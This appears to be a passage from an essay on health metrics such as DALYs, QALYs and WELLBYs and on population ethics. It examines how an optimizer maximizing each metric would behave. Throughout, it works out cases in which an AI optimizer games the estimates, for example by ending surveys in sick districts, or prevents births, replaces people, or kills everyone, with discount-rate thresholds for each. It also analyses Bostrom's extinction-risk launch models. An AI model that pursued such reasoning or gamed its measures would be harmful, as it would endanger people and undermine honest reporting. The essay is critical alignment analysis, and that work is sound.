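The ideal age at death in this table rises with a person's actual age at death. Someone who dies at about 77 should, by this table, have lived to 94. If she lives to 82 instead, the ideal is 95, so her five extra years reduce the loss by only 3.9 years. In general, the loss avoided per extra year lived is 1 minus the product of the reference population's death rate and average years left at that age. If a third of 100-year-olds die each year and they have 2.5 years left on average, an extra year reduces the loss by less than 0.2 years.

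This table puts everyone aged 85 and over in one group, so delaying a death within that group saves exactly zero years. Finer tables move the drop to zero to a later age, but every table has a last age group. *The Burden of Disease due to COVID-19 (BoCO-19)* explains that the standard method assigns some remaining years even to people who die at 100 or older. Every death therefore adds to the measured burden, and within the last age group a later death adds as much as an earlier one.

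Those extra years can still add YLD. A treatment that let people live to 150 instead of 105, with only mild ailments that carry a disability weight of 0.05, would give each patient 45 more years. With a matching quality weight of 0.95, that is a gain of about 43 QALYs. But if the life table assigns the same remaining life expectancy at every age from 105 onward, the treatment would save no YLL and add 2.25 YLD, so it would count as harmful in DALYs.

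The same arithmetic applies to ordinary patients. An 86-year-old with arthritis will add 7.60 YLL to the total whenever she dies, and every year until then adds her disability weight. An optimizer that minimized the total over all future years would do best if she died now. With future losses discounted at 3%, delaying her death by a year would reduce the 7.60 by about 0.23, but people with disability weights above that would still add less to the total by dying now.

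If YLLs were measured from a single ideal age that nobody reaches, such as 150, each extra year lived would prevent one full YLL. This would also change how diseases rank. In WHO's table, a newborn's death counts about 12 times as much as a death at 85. With an ideal age of 150, it would count 2.3 times as much, and diseases of old age would dominate the list. The present table describes today's early deaths reasonably well, and its flaw appears only when someone minimizes the resulting total.

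### Who uses the rankings

The World Bank introduced DALYs to many governments in its *World Development Report 1993*, which used cost per DALY to recommend packages of cheap health services. A project in two Tanzanian districts later compared spending with the local burden of disease. In one district, according to The Economist's *For 80 cents more* (2002), malaria caused 30% of the years of life lost and received 5% of the budget, while tuberculosis caused less than 4% and received 22%. The districts moved money towards the neglected diseases, and child mortality fell.

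This is probably the best use of such figures, because they exposed a mismatch that nobody had defended. But a ranking of burdens does not show where the next dollar would do the most good. Tuberculosis may have caused few deaths partly because the districts were paying to treat it. An optimizer that matched spending to burden alone would cut successful programmes, then restore them when the disease returned.

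Cost per DALY averted avoids that mistake, but it depends on an estimate of what each programme achieves. In 2011 the charity evaluator GiveWell checked a widely cited figure of $3.41 per DALY averted for treating intestinal worms. It found five errors, and correcting them raised the cost to about $326. Donors who relied on the original figure would have overestimated the programme's cost-effectiveness almost a hundredfold.

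International agencies also disagree about the totals. According to Kassebaum and colleagues, WHO started from the study's 2010 results, then changed them for 60 countries and 12 groups of causes, using estimates by WHO and other UN agencies. WHO also altered some disability weights. WHO (2026) has since published new estimates of its own for 2000 to 2023. Campbell writes that a Lancet commission plans to measure this century's threats to health, including human extinction, in DALYs, although minimizing DALYs can count against adding even fairly healthy people to the population.

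### Improving the estimate instead of people's health

The 2023 figure of 2.80 billion DALYs is an estimate, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 2.57 to 3.08 billion. That interval is wider than the entire burden of injuries. Researchers produce the estimate by combining more than 120,000 sources on diseases and injuries, correcting them for known biases and filling the gaps with statistical models. Bhutta (2025), in *Global Burden of Disease 2023*, notes that the first published study covered 106 conditions in eight regions, while the current one covers 375 in 204 countries and territories. Bhutta warns that this growth creates new challenges for accuracy and for validity in places without data.

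The study's uncertainty intervals for the effects of risk factors usually allow for disagreement between studies, but *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* makes an exception for tobacco because of concerns about how wide intervals would be interpreted in policy. This choice may be wise for communication, but it also shows that people can adjust the published numbers with an audience in mind. An optimizer could learn to argue for adjustments that suited it.

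Past figures can change too, because each round replaces all earlier estimates. The estimate of DALYs lost worldwide in 1990 rose from 2.50 billion in the 2010 round to 2.74 billion in the 2023 round. New data and better methods are good reasons for such a revision, but an optimizer rewarded for reducing DALYs since 1990 would gain more by raising the 1990 estimate by 240 million than by eliminating heart disease, which accounts for 193 million DALYs a year.

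An optimizer could also exploit missing data. Where a country has no reliable figures for a disease, the models use data from other places and years. The optimizer could lower the estimated burden in a very sick district by ending the survey there, because the model would then fill the gap with data from healthier districts nearby. Complete death registration would make this much harder for YLL, but many of the poorest countries lack it, and YLD depends on surveys and clinic records almost everywhere.

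## What each measure implies about births, replacement and extinction

An optimizer powerful enough to decide how many people are born, or whether anyone stays alive, would have options that no health ministry considers. Its incentive to use them would depend mostly on whether its objective was a total or an average, and whether it was a measure of something good or bad.

| Objective | Effect of one more birth | Score of an empty world |
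|---|---|---|
| Fewest deaths over all future years | Worse, by one death | 0, the best possible |
| Lowest crude death rate | Better for decades once the child survives infancy, then worse | Undefined |
| Highest life expectancy, healthy or overall | None if the child's risks are typical | Undefined |
| Most QALYs lived in total | Better if the child's lifetime total is above zero | 0, worse than any positive total |
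| Fewest DALYs in total | Worse, because every death adds some | 0, the best possible |

### Deaths and DALYs as totals

Because everyone dies exactly once, the number of future deaths over an unlimited period equals the number of people alive now plus the number born later. Medicine can postpone deaths but cannot reduce this total, so an optimizer that minimized it would not improve its score by curing cancer, only by preventing births.

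An optimizer that minimizes total deaths might be able to prevent future deaths only by killing everyone. Our World in Data puts the world's deaths in 2025 at 63 million, and other estimates are slightly lower, so this example uses 62 million a year. Killing all 8.2 billion people now would cause as many deaths as 132 ordinary years, and nobody would die after that. An optimizer that counted deaths over more than 132 years would therefore count fewer if it killed everyone. If it discounted future deaths at a yearly rate r, an endless 62 million deaths a year would count as 62 million divided by r, which is more than 8.2 billion whenever r is below about 0.76%.

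The same calculation works for DALYs. The world's median age is a little over 30, a figure the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Someone of about that age has roughly 55 years left in the reference life table, so if everyone died, the loss would be around 8.2 billion × 55, or 450 billion DALYs.

| | Ordinary year | Everyone dies now | Years to break even | Killing everyone scores better at discount rates below |
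|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 62 million | 8.2 billion | 132 | 0.76% |
| DALYs | 2.8 billion | 450 billion | about 160 | 0.62% |

These figures assume that yearly losses stay constant and that all the years of life lost to a death are counted in the year it occurs. Yearly deaths will almost certainly rise. Pew Research Center reports a UN projection of 10.2 billion people in 2100. If the population is stable at that size and people live to 85 on average, about 120 million will die each year. If yearly deaths rise steadily to that level, the break-even point for deaths comes after about 87 years and the critical discount rate is about 1.2%.

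The DALY figure could be higher or lower. If the yearly total kept growing as it did between 2010 and 2023, the break-even point would come after about 120 years. But deaths at older ages add fewer DALYs, and the United Nations expects more than half of all deaths to occur at 80 or over by the late 2050s, up from 17% in 1995. This shift would postpone the break-even point, as would better health. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* attributes 1.27 billion of the 2.80 billion DALYs to the modifiable risks it covers, such as high blood pressure and smoking. Removing all these risks would move the break-even point to about 290 years but not eliminate it, since every death adds some DALYs.

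Whether a discount rate rules out killing everyone may depend on its allowance for catastrophe. The British Treasury's 1.5% rate for health is above every threshold here, so it seems to rule this out, but one percentage point of it is an allowance for unforeseen catastrophe. An optimizer confident that it could prevent catastrophes would have grounds for using the remaining 0.5%, which is below every threshold.

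Discounting future deaths does not protect births. At 3%, a death 73 years from now counts as 0.11 of a death today, so preventing a birth improves the score by 0.11. Saving someone who then lives another 40 years replaces a death now with a later one that counts as 0.30, an improvement of 0.70. Contraception is cheap, and preventing six births improves the score about as much as saving one life.

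If the optimizer could stop births without killing everyone, that would be the better plan. Sterilizing the whole population would lead to the same 8.2 billion deaths, but most would come decades later and so count for less under any discounting. In DALYs, people who lived out their lives would lose far fewer than 55 years each. Minimizing either total is therefore more likely to produce a last generation that receives excellent medical care and has no children.

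### Life expectancy and other averages

Life expectancy does not depend on population size, so a world of 1,000 people who live to 85 ranks above a world of 8 billion who live to 84, even though the larger world contains 672 billion years of life and the smaller one 85,000. An optimizer could move towards the smaller world without killing anyone, by letting only the healthiest couples have children. The total number of deaths would also fall, so adding a death count to the objective would not prevent this.

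The philosopher Derek Parfit used a similar example to argue against judging populations by their average quality of life. As Campbell retells it, Adam and Eve have wonderful lives in one world. In another, they have the same lives and a quadrillion other people live almost as well. The second world ranks as worse because its average is lower, a result Campbell calls absurd.

Life expectancy is undefined in an empty world because calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. Life expectancy at birth becomes undefined earlier, in the first year without births, because there is no infant death rate to start the life table. An optimizer's response depends on how the software handles missing values, which a programmer might decide without much thought. If the software records them as zero, extinction is the worst possible result. If it skips missing years, extinction doesn't lower the average,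 and an optimizer that expected life expectancy to fall could protect its average by ending births before the decline.

### Total QALYs

A total of QALYs lived avoids that problem, because an empty world scores zero and almost any realistic population scores more. An optimizer maximizing this total would have a strong reason to prevent extinction, unless negative quality weights outweighed the positive ones. But it would also have a reason to add people with a low quality of life. A hundred billion people at quality 0.1 produce 10 billion QALYs a year, while 10 billion people at 0.9 produce 9 billion.

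With a fixed budget, the optimizer would build the crowded world only if keeping someone at 0.1 cost less than a ninth as much as keeping someone at 0.9. Severe illness is often expensive, so keeping people in good health might well produce QALYs more cheaply. A bad ranking does harm only if the optimizer can bring about the misranked outcomes and has a reason to choose them.

Replacement is a more immediate concern. A 75-year-old with ten years left at quality 0.7 has 7 QALYs to come, while a newborn with 73 years at 0.85 has about 62. Where food or housing limits the population, replacing the older person with the newborn raises total QALYs. Extra births would also compete with ordinary medicine for funding. If a health service paid £25,000 per QALY, discounted future QALYs at 3.5% a year and counted the QALYs of children who would not otherwise exist, it would pay up to about £560,000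 for one more birth.

### Three reasons for averting DALYs

Every birth adds to the total DALY burden, yet agencies sensibly use DALYs averted to compare vaccines and clinics. Campbell considers three justifications for this practice and finds a difficult case for each.

On the *individual improvement* justification, a programme is good to the extent that it makes particular people healthier than they would otherwise have been. The Zika epidemic of 2015–16 is the difficult case. The virus can cause microcephaly, an abnormally small head and underdeveloped brain in a baby. Reported cases of microcephaly in Brazil rose from about 200 a year to 5,280 in the period from November 2015 to February 2016, with an average loss of around 30 DALYs per case by one estimate. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised couples travelling to affected areas to wait at least three months after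 the trip before conceiving. In Puerto Rico, a network of clinics offered free reversible contraception to women who wanted to delay pregnancy.

These programmes may have averted many DALYs, but it is hard to identify a child whose health they improved. A child conceived months later is a different person because they come from a different egg and sperm. If the delay worked, a healthy child was born instead of another child who would have had microcephaly. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It extends beyond contraception, because any large policy affects who meets whom and when they conceive. Parfit thought that within a century or two of a community choosing between two such policies, nobody alive there would have been born under the other policy.

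The *ideal health* justification avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on who the individuals are. Its aim is to bring the population closer to a state in which everyone lives to an advanced age without disease, and replacing a sick child with a healthy one does that. Campbell tests this justification with the example of infertility. Suppose a treatment averts 5 DALYs for a couple, who then have a child. The child lives to 80, which is 6.6 years short of the ideal of 86.6, so the birth adds 6.6 DALYs. The treatment has therefore increased the burden of disease by 1.6 DALYs, even though nobody is worse off.

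Campbell's numbers make the treatment look better than it should. Infertility has a disability weight of 0.011, so 20 years of it for both partners comes to 0.44 DALYs, well below Campbell's 5. The child's loss should also be larger. Turner and colleagues warn against subtracting age at death from life expectancy at birth, because someone who has reached 80 can expect to live beyond that average. In WHO's reference table, a death between 80 and 84 counts as 12.5 years lost, so the treatment would add about 28 times as many DALYs as it averted.

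The *simple* justification counts every additional year of healthy life, whoever lives it. It supports both delayed conception during Zika and the infertility treatment. Its problem is that it counts merely adding people as a benefit. A child who lives to 80 in good health would add nearly 80 healthy years, so almost all the measured benefit of treating infertility would come from the child's life and very little from helping the couple. Campbell also finds it odd to treat a person's non-existence as a loss of health, since nobody suffers it. Many people share the philosopher Jan Narveson's view that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people".

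Human extinction still gives Campbell a reason to prefer the simple justification. Under individual improvement, a disaster tomorrow would count for the health that people alive now would lose, but preventing one a century away might improve no particular person's health. Under ideal health, survival adds to the burden because people continue to develop conditions such as heart disease and back pain, and Campbell observes that this seems to support speeding up extinction. Only the simple justification counts the healthy years of future generations in favour of survival. At present rates, there would be at least 5.4 billion healthy years per calendar year, which is the 8.2 billion years that people live minus the 2.8 billion DALYs.

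Campbell is probably right about this, but the simple justification changes the measure. Once the healthy years of extra people count as DALYs averted, minimizing DALYs amounts to maximizing total healthy years. An optimizer given that objective would have the same reasons as a QALY maximizer to add people and replace them.

### The repugnant conclusion and Arrhenius's theorems

The world of 100 billion very sick people is a health version of Parfit's repugnant conclusion, which says that for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Anyone who ranks populations by total welfare has to accept this, since enough tiny amounts of welfare add up to more than any fixed sum.

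Switching from totals to another formula does not solve the problem. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems showing that plausible principles for ranking populations contradict one another. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, presents the simplest, which has four premises:

1. *Quality.* Some population of equally excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, of lives barely worth living.
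2. *Dominance addition.* Making everyone in a population better off while also adding people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.
3. *Inequality aversion.* If a group of well-off people lives alongside enough badly-off people, it would be at least as good for all of them to be equal at some level in between, even a level only slightly above that of the badly off.
4. *Egalitarian dominance.* If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.

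We can show the contradiction with a welfare scale where 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. World A is the excellent population in the quality premise, and welfare levels 1, 2 and 3 are lives barely worth living.

| World | People and welfare |
|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 90 |
| B | The same 10 billion at 91, and another 990 billion at 1 |
| C | 1,000 billion at 2 |
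| D | 1,000 billion at 3 |

Everybody in A is better off in B, and the extra people have lives worth living, so dominance addition implies that B is at least as good as A. Inequality aversion implies that C is at least as good as B. (If 990 billion extra people are not enough, the premise guarantees that some larger number is.) Egalitarian dominance implies that D is better than C, so D is better than A. But the quality premise implies that A is at least as good as D, so at least one premise must be false. This argument assumes that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if D is better than C and C is at least as good as A, D is better than A.

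Every health measure violates one of these premises. Total QALYs violate quality, because enough people at 0.01 outscore any fixed population at 0.9. Life expectancy violates dominance addition, because adding people with shorter lives can lower the average even if everyone else lives longer. Total DALYs also violate dominance addition, because each extra person adds to the total. Adjusting disability weights or reference tables would not prevent these violations.

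A few philosophers simply accept the repugnant conclusion, which removes the quality premise. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, answers them with a theorem that needs less. Its quality premise mainly excludes a worse result, the *very* repugnant conclusion, in which enough lives barely worth living can make up for any amount of agony and still outrank a world of excellent lives. One could accept the original conclusion and reject this one by giving suffering extra weight. The proof goes through five worlds:

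| World | Why it is no better than the world in the row above |
|---|---|
| A vast population, everyone at 1 or 2 | |
| Some excellent lives, and a vast number at 1 | Losses to a few well-off people are acceptable if enough worse-off people gain |
| The same excellent lives, and some people in agony | Adding lives worth living is no worse than adding enough lives of agony |
| Fewer excellent lives, and some people at 3 | Making enough barely good lives excellent can outweigh the agony of a few |
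| As many people as in the top row, everyone at 3 | Adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding any number at 3 |

No world in the table is better than the one above it, so the bottom world cannot be better than the top one. But the two have the same number of people and everyone in the bottom world is better off, so by egalitarian dominance the bottom world must be better.

### Whether a powerful AI should have a single utility function

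A utility function gives every outcome a number and so ranks all outcomes in a single order. Eckersley cites theorems showing that any such ranking must violate at least one strong ethical intuition, and a system that follows the ranking strictly will act against that intuition whenever it has the chance. Eckersley therefore argues that a machine that makes high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a utility function. The argument also applies to rigid bureaucracies, and Eckersley gives the QALY as an example of a metric with this problem. A program that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests already trades length of life against quality of life and fertility.

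Having the machine learn its objective from human choices does not solve the problem. Eckersley points out that people's choices contain the same conflicts, so a learned utility function will still break one of the principles. Combining several theories into one score does not work either. Suppose we add total welfare to 8 billion times average welfare, which gives the two equal weight in today's world. Eight billion people with a welfare of 0.8 each then score 12.8 billion, and 800 billion people at 0.1 score 80.8 billion. The average hardly affects the result once the population is large, so the combined score still leads to the repugnant conclusion.

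Eckersley recommends building uncertainty into the objective, and conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and contain no uncertainty will nearly always try to disempower others. That conjecture does not follow from the theorems, which concern how to rank populations and have no premises about power. The main argument also has a gap, because Arrhenius's 2011 proof does not require a complete ranking. A machine that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked therefore cannot satisfy all the premises either. Leaving them unranked does help it avoid acting on a wrong comparison, but it must still act when all its options are unranked against each other.

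One reply to Eckersley is to accept an unwelcome conclusion and give up one intuition for the sake of consistency. If the repugnant conclusion is true, a machine that maximizes total welfare is making no mistake. Eckersley considers this reply irresponsible while philosophers and voters disagree so much about which conclusion to accept. That seems right for a powerful optimizer, which, unlike a philosopher in a seminar, could crowd the planet by acting on the conclusion.

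Another reply is to reject a premise. The philosopher Simon Knutsson denies that raising happy people's welfare can make up for somebody else's suffering, and he counts it against a theory if it implies otherwise. This blocks the 2011 proof at the step where making lives excellent outweighs the agony of a few. But nobody suffers in the four-premise theorem, so this denial alone does not block it. The most extreme form of the principle, that no amount of happiness can outweigh any suffering, would also be dangerous to give an optimizer, because it would rank an empty world above every world that contained suffering.

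Others reject transitivity. We could then keep every comparison in the tables and accept that they form a cycle. Arrhenius responds that the theorems can be restated in terms of what one ought to choose, without assuming transitivity, and that they then lead to a situation in which every available action is wrong. A machine with circular preferences could also keep moving from one world to the next, with each step counted as an improvement, much like the optimizer that collected points by repeatedly changing its plans for one patient.

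The theorems may matter less for particular decisions. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* raises the possibility that all the rival theories favour the same climate policy, so nobody would have to settle the dispute before acting. This is more reassuring for a government choosing among a few policies than for an optimizer searching a huge range of options, where the option that scores best on one theory may rank very low on the others.

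The most practical reply is to prevent the optimizer from controlling population size. If every option contains the same number of people, total and average QALYs always rank the options the same way, and neither quality nor dominance addition applies. Kenneth Arrow's theorem identifies a similar obstacle to combining people's preferences in fixed populations, but Arrhenius notes that the usual remedy is to allow comparisons of welfare between people. When population size varies, the contradictions remain even with complete information about everyone's welfare.

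Fixing only the number of people would still allow the optimizer to replace some people with others, as in the case of the newborn and the 75-year-old. Fixing their identities would prevent that, but it is possible only for people who already exist. Almost any large health programme changes who is born later, so a rule against affecting future births, taken literally, would forbid nearly all of them. A workable rule would have to let people make their own decisions about having children and give the optimizer no credit or blame for the births that followed.

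An optimizer under that rule could still count the health of future people, but it would then have to compare the different people who might exist. It could avoid this by counting only people alive today, but then extinction would matter only because of the years of life those people lost. Bostrom estimates that launching a superintelligent AI would raise their life expectancy even with nearly a 97% chance of killing everyone, if success gave each of them 1,400 more years instead of the 40 they would otherwise have.

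## Maximizing expected life-years when everyone's life is at risk

An optimizer can rarely predict exactly what an action will do, so it needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty. The usual rule is to maximize the expected value of the objective, which is the sum of each possible score multiplied by its probability. A treatment with a 10% chance of adding 50 years of life has an expected gain of 5 years. This rule works well for a health ministry with many patients because luck averages out. If ten thousand people get the treatment, they will gain close to 50,000 years in total. Luck can't average out when a single gamble decides whether everyone lives, and a large enough gain in years can then outweigh a high chance of killing everybody.

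### The simple model

One example is the calculation Bostrom published in February 2026 for people alive today. He compares never building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with launching it immediately. He assumes that the launch kills everyone with probability x, and that if it succeeds, the AI's medical research ends ageing. He likens the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness.

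Without superintelligence, Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years, the rounded difference between a life expectancy at birth of about 73 and a median age of just over 30. For a successful launch, the paper holds everybody's death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. A constant yearly death rate m gives a life expectancy of 1/m, or about 1,400 years in this case. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

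(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The 40 is probably a little low, because people who have reached 30 can expect to live past 73, but using 50 would lower the threshold by less than a percentage point.

The general formula also allows for quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality weights. The paper gives these thresholds:

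| Life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Ordinary QALY weights have a maximum of 1, so someone now at 0.85 can improve by less than a fifth. For most people, these weights could not produce the values in the last two columns, so Bostrom's quality weights must cover much more than health.

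### Discounting the prize

At a discount rate ρ, a life with a constant death rate m is worth 1/(m + ρ) years. The thresholds below come from applying this formula to the two death rates in Bostrom's paper, assuming no change in quality of life. The thresholds themselves are not in the paper.

| Discount rate | Value of life without superintelligence | Value of life after success | Highest risk worth taking |
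|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 years | 1,400 years | 97% |
| 1.5% | 25.0 | 63.6 | 61% |
| 3% | 18.2 | 32.6 | 44% |
| 5% | 13.3 | 19.7 | 32% |

An optimizer using the British Treasury's discount rate for health would therefore accept a 50% chance of killing everyone, but would refuse it using the discount rate most common in global health. Economists chose those rates for comparing things like vaccines and clinics.

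Discounting also limits how much a longer lifespan can raise the threshold. Some readers objected that 1,400 years was arbitrary and that a billion would have been just as defensible. At a 3% discount rate, a billion-year life is worth 33.3 years, which raises the threshold only from 44% to 45%. The assumption of a constant death rate matters more. If everyone would otherwise live exactly 40 more years, those years are worth 23.3 at the same rate, and the threshold falls to 28%.

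### Waiting for a safer launch

The choice is not really between now and never, because safety research might reduce the risk. In Bostrom's next model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year while 2.5% of people die annually from other causes. If the initial risk is p₀ and it declines at a continuous rate r, the best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately if this is negative. For an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the answer is 9.4 years, when the remaining risk is about 19%. Another year would then lower the risk by about two percentage points. It would also cost the lives of 2.5% of people, about four-fifths of whom would have survived a launch, so the gain and the loss are about equal.

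Later versions add a 3% discount rate, then assume that life after success is twice as good, and finally give extra years a diminishing value. That last step reflects the fact that most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom's main version raises a person's discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Someone with this curve would need about a 60% chance of doubling their years before accepting the bet. For an initial risk of 50%, Bostrom reports these delays:

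| Model | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With 3% discounting | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| And life twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| And diminishing value | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Bostrom concludes that the adjustments do not overturn the basic result. That is fair for the last two columns, but in the first the recommended delay ranges from zero to 29 years. Diminishing value also restrains the optimizer less than one might expect. In the last row, it launches with a remaining risk of 48%, 21% or 4%, depending on how fast safety improves.

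Discounting favours waiting if success would only make life longer, because most of the gain lies far in the future. But if success would also make life much better, discounting favours acting sooner so that the improvement starts earlier.

A more detailed model separates the years before anyone can build the system from a deliberate pause afterwards. It assumes that safety work speeds up once researchers can study the real system, with the risk falling at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for another year, and then more slowly. In one scenario, where the technology is five years away and the initial risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If the optimizer could also speed up development, it would skip the five years and still pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's advice is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause.

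The case for hurrying depends heavily on the assumptions that this burst of progress will happen and that whoever holds the finished system will be willing to wait. Bostrom adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for example by driving the work into secret or military programmes.

Another version includes imperfect safety tests, so the optimizer launches after good results and waits after bad ones. Testing can make it more or less cautious. In one scenario the average risk at launch falls from 15.1% to 11.5%, while in another it rises from 15.4% to 16.9% because good results bring the launch forward by about two years on average.

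Giving priority to the worse off also tends to shorten the wait. People who are poor or in pain have less to lose, and those who are old or seriously ill may not survive a long delay.

### What the calculation leaves out

The models treat extinction as only the deaths of the people now alive. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) distinguishes extinction risk from the risk of individual death because people can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, and extinction removes that hedge.

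Counting future people can reverse the advice. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Haggstrom cites Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. The claim requires at least 10^16 future lives, and an optimizer that counted them all would let 100 million living people die for that reduction in risk. Both papers multiply probabilities by very large numbers but reach opposite extremes because they count different people. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept higher risks.

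Even slight concern for later generations changes the results a lot. One reader of Bostrom's paper recalculated the basic timing model, assuming people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait before launch grows from 8 months to 11 years. Each person's life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch drops from about 19% to 6%.

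Bostrom replies that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. It may be one part of a more complex view, and he thinks it is worth working out what each part implies. The paper also states that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom regards such disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for reckless advice. These disclaimers are reasonable in a philosophy paper, but an optimizer whose only objective was the life-years of existing people would have no other values to restrain it.

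Many people alive today also want things other than more years for themselves, such as for their children to live or for the world not to end. Bostrom argues that concern for family may roughly cancel out, because concern for children favours waiting and concern for elderly parents favours speed. He leaves the wish for humanity to survive to a separate analysis. Haggstrom thinks most people would reject the gamble even at risks far below the models' thresholds for launching, and that a launch should at least require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery comparison supports him, since a surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds are.

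Critics also complain that the paper gives little attention to other ways of extending life. It models a sudden fall in death rates before the launch, which lengthens the best pause, but does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. If ordinary medicine had, for example, a one-in-five chance of giving everybody now alive the same 1,400 years, average life expectancy without superintelligence would be 312 years, and the threshold in the simple model would fall from 97% to 78%. Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but notes that progress has been slow.

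The long lives might also go to only a few people. If a tenth of the population got 1,400 years and everyone else still got 40, the average would be 176, and an optimizer maximizing total life-years would accept up to a 77% risk of killing everyone. Nine people in ten would face that risk with nothing to gain. Another reader imagined that only 3,000 billionaires benefited, which would raise the average to about 40.0005 years and lower the highest acceptable risk to roughly 1 in 80,000. Bostrom discusses at length how the best date differs between old and young or rich and poor, but leaves most questions about who would receive the benefits outside the paper's scope.

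### Attitude to risk as a separate choice

A health measure scores outcomes but does not determine how large a chance of disaster to accept for a better score. The table below applies five scoring rules to the simple gamble, treating every life as exactly 40 or 1,400 years long and immediate death as zero.

| Points for L more years of life | 40 years | 1,400 years | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
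| L | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| L to the power 0.74 | 15.3 | 213 | 93% |
| L / (L + 40) | 0.50 | 0.97 | 49% |
| L, capped at 60 | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| L, capped at 40 | 40 | 40 | None |

The first three rules all rank a longer life above a shorter one, so for one person they differ only when the choice involves uncertainty. Better life tables or surveys of health states could not show which rule is right.

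Without an upper limit on points, a large enough prize justifies any risk short of certain death. Under the first rule, 40,000 years would be just enough to justify a 99.9% risk. The optimizer would also keep gambling after it won. If each gamble had a 97% risk of killing everyone and otherwise multiplied the survivors' years by 35, expected years would rise by 5% every time. After three gambles, the chance that anyone was still alive would be 27 in a million.

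A cap prevents this, but it also gives no value to years beyond the cap, even when they involve no risk. Bostrom considers the similar "full cup" view, that living much past 70 adds little to a person's life. This view would justify much longer delays, partly because the young have most to lose from an early launch. Bostrom rejects it, arguing that extra years seem unappealing in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The third rule in the table avoids the problem, because it rules out any risk above 50% and still gives some value to every extra year.

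If the optimizer scores each person and adds up the results, none of the five rules treats extinction as worse than the same expected number of separate deaths. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as killing a random 97% of people for certain. A reader put this comparison to Bostrom, arguing that most people would find the second plan morally reprehensible and that the first is worse because survivors of the second could rebuild. Bostrom answered that the simple model was meant to show only that launching raises life expectancy when the risk is below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same.

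An optimizer that only adds up people's scores could not take those reasons into account. Applying a flattening curve to the population's total years, instead of to each person's, would make the optimizer prefer the certain loss of half the population to an even chance of losing everyone. Someone would still have to choose how sharply the curve flattens.

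## Life satisfaction and measures that favour the worse off

Economists and philosophers have proposed two main ways to fix measures such as QALYs and DALYs. One is to add up people's satisfaction with their lives as a whole, instead of only their health. The other is to give more weight to gains for people who are badly off.

### Wellbeing-adjusted life years

A wellbeing-adjusted life year (WELLBY) is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. The scores come from surveys that ask "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guide to assessing spending proposals, lets officials put a price on a WELLBY. The government's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) recommended £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The lower end comes from the government's value for a QALY, £70,158.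 People without health problems score about 8 on average, and the paper assumes that being dead equals a score of 1. The difference of 7 points makes a QALY worth 7 WELLBYs, so a WELLBY is worth about £10,000.

Life satisfaction covers much that EQ-5D omits. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) reports that unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives than other people for as long as they are out of work, and that loneliness also lowers wellbeing. A WELLBY maximizer that locked people up would lose points if they missed their freedom, even when they stayed healthy and calm.

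The measure also uses a disabled person's own view of her life rather than the public's. But the disability objection now applies to people who are less satisfied with their lives, such as lonely people. If being dead counts as 2, a year of life is worth 6 WELLBYs for someone at 8 and only 2 for someone at 4. An optimizer would therefore save one person at 8 ahead of two people at 4.

### Which score is as bad as being dead?

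The score that counts as equivalent to being dead is the neutral point, N. Ignoring discounting and other people's grief, saving a life is worth

(life satisfaction − N) × years gained

Suppose a health service can either save someone who would live another 30 years with a life satisfaction of 7, or give 50 people therapy that raises each person's life satisfaction by one point for two years.

| Neutral point | Saving one life | Therapy for 50 people |
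|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210 WELLBYs | 100 WELLBYs |
| 2 | 150 | 100 |
| 5 | 60 | 100 |

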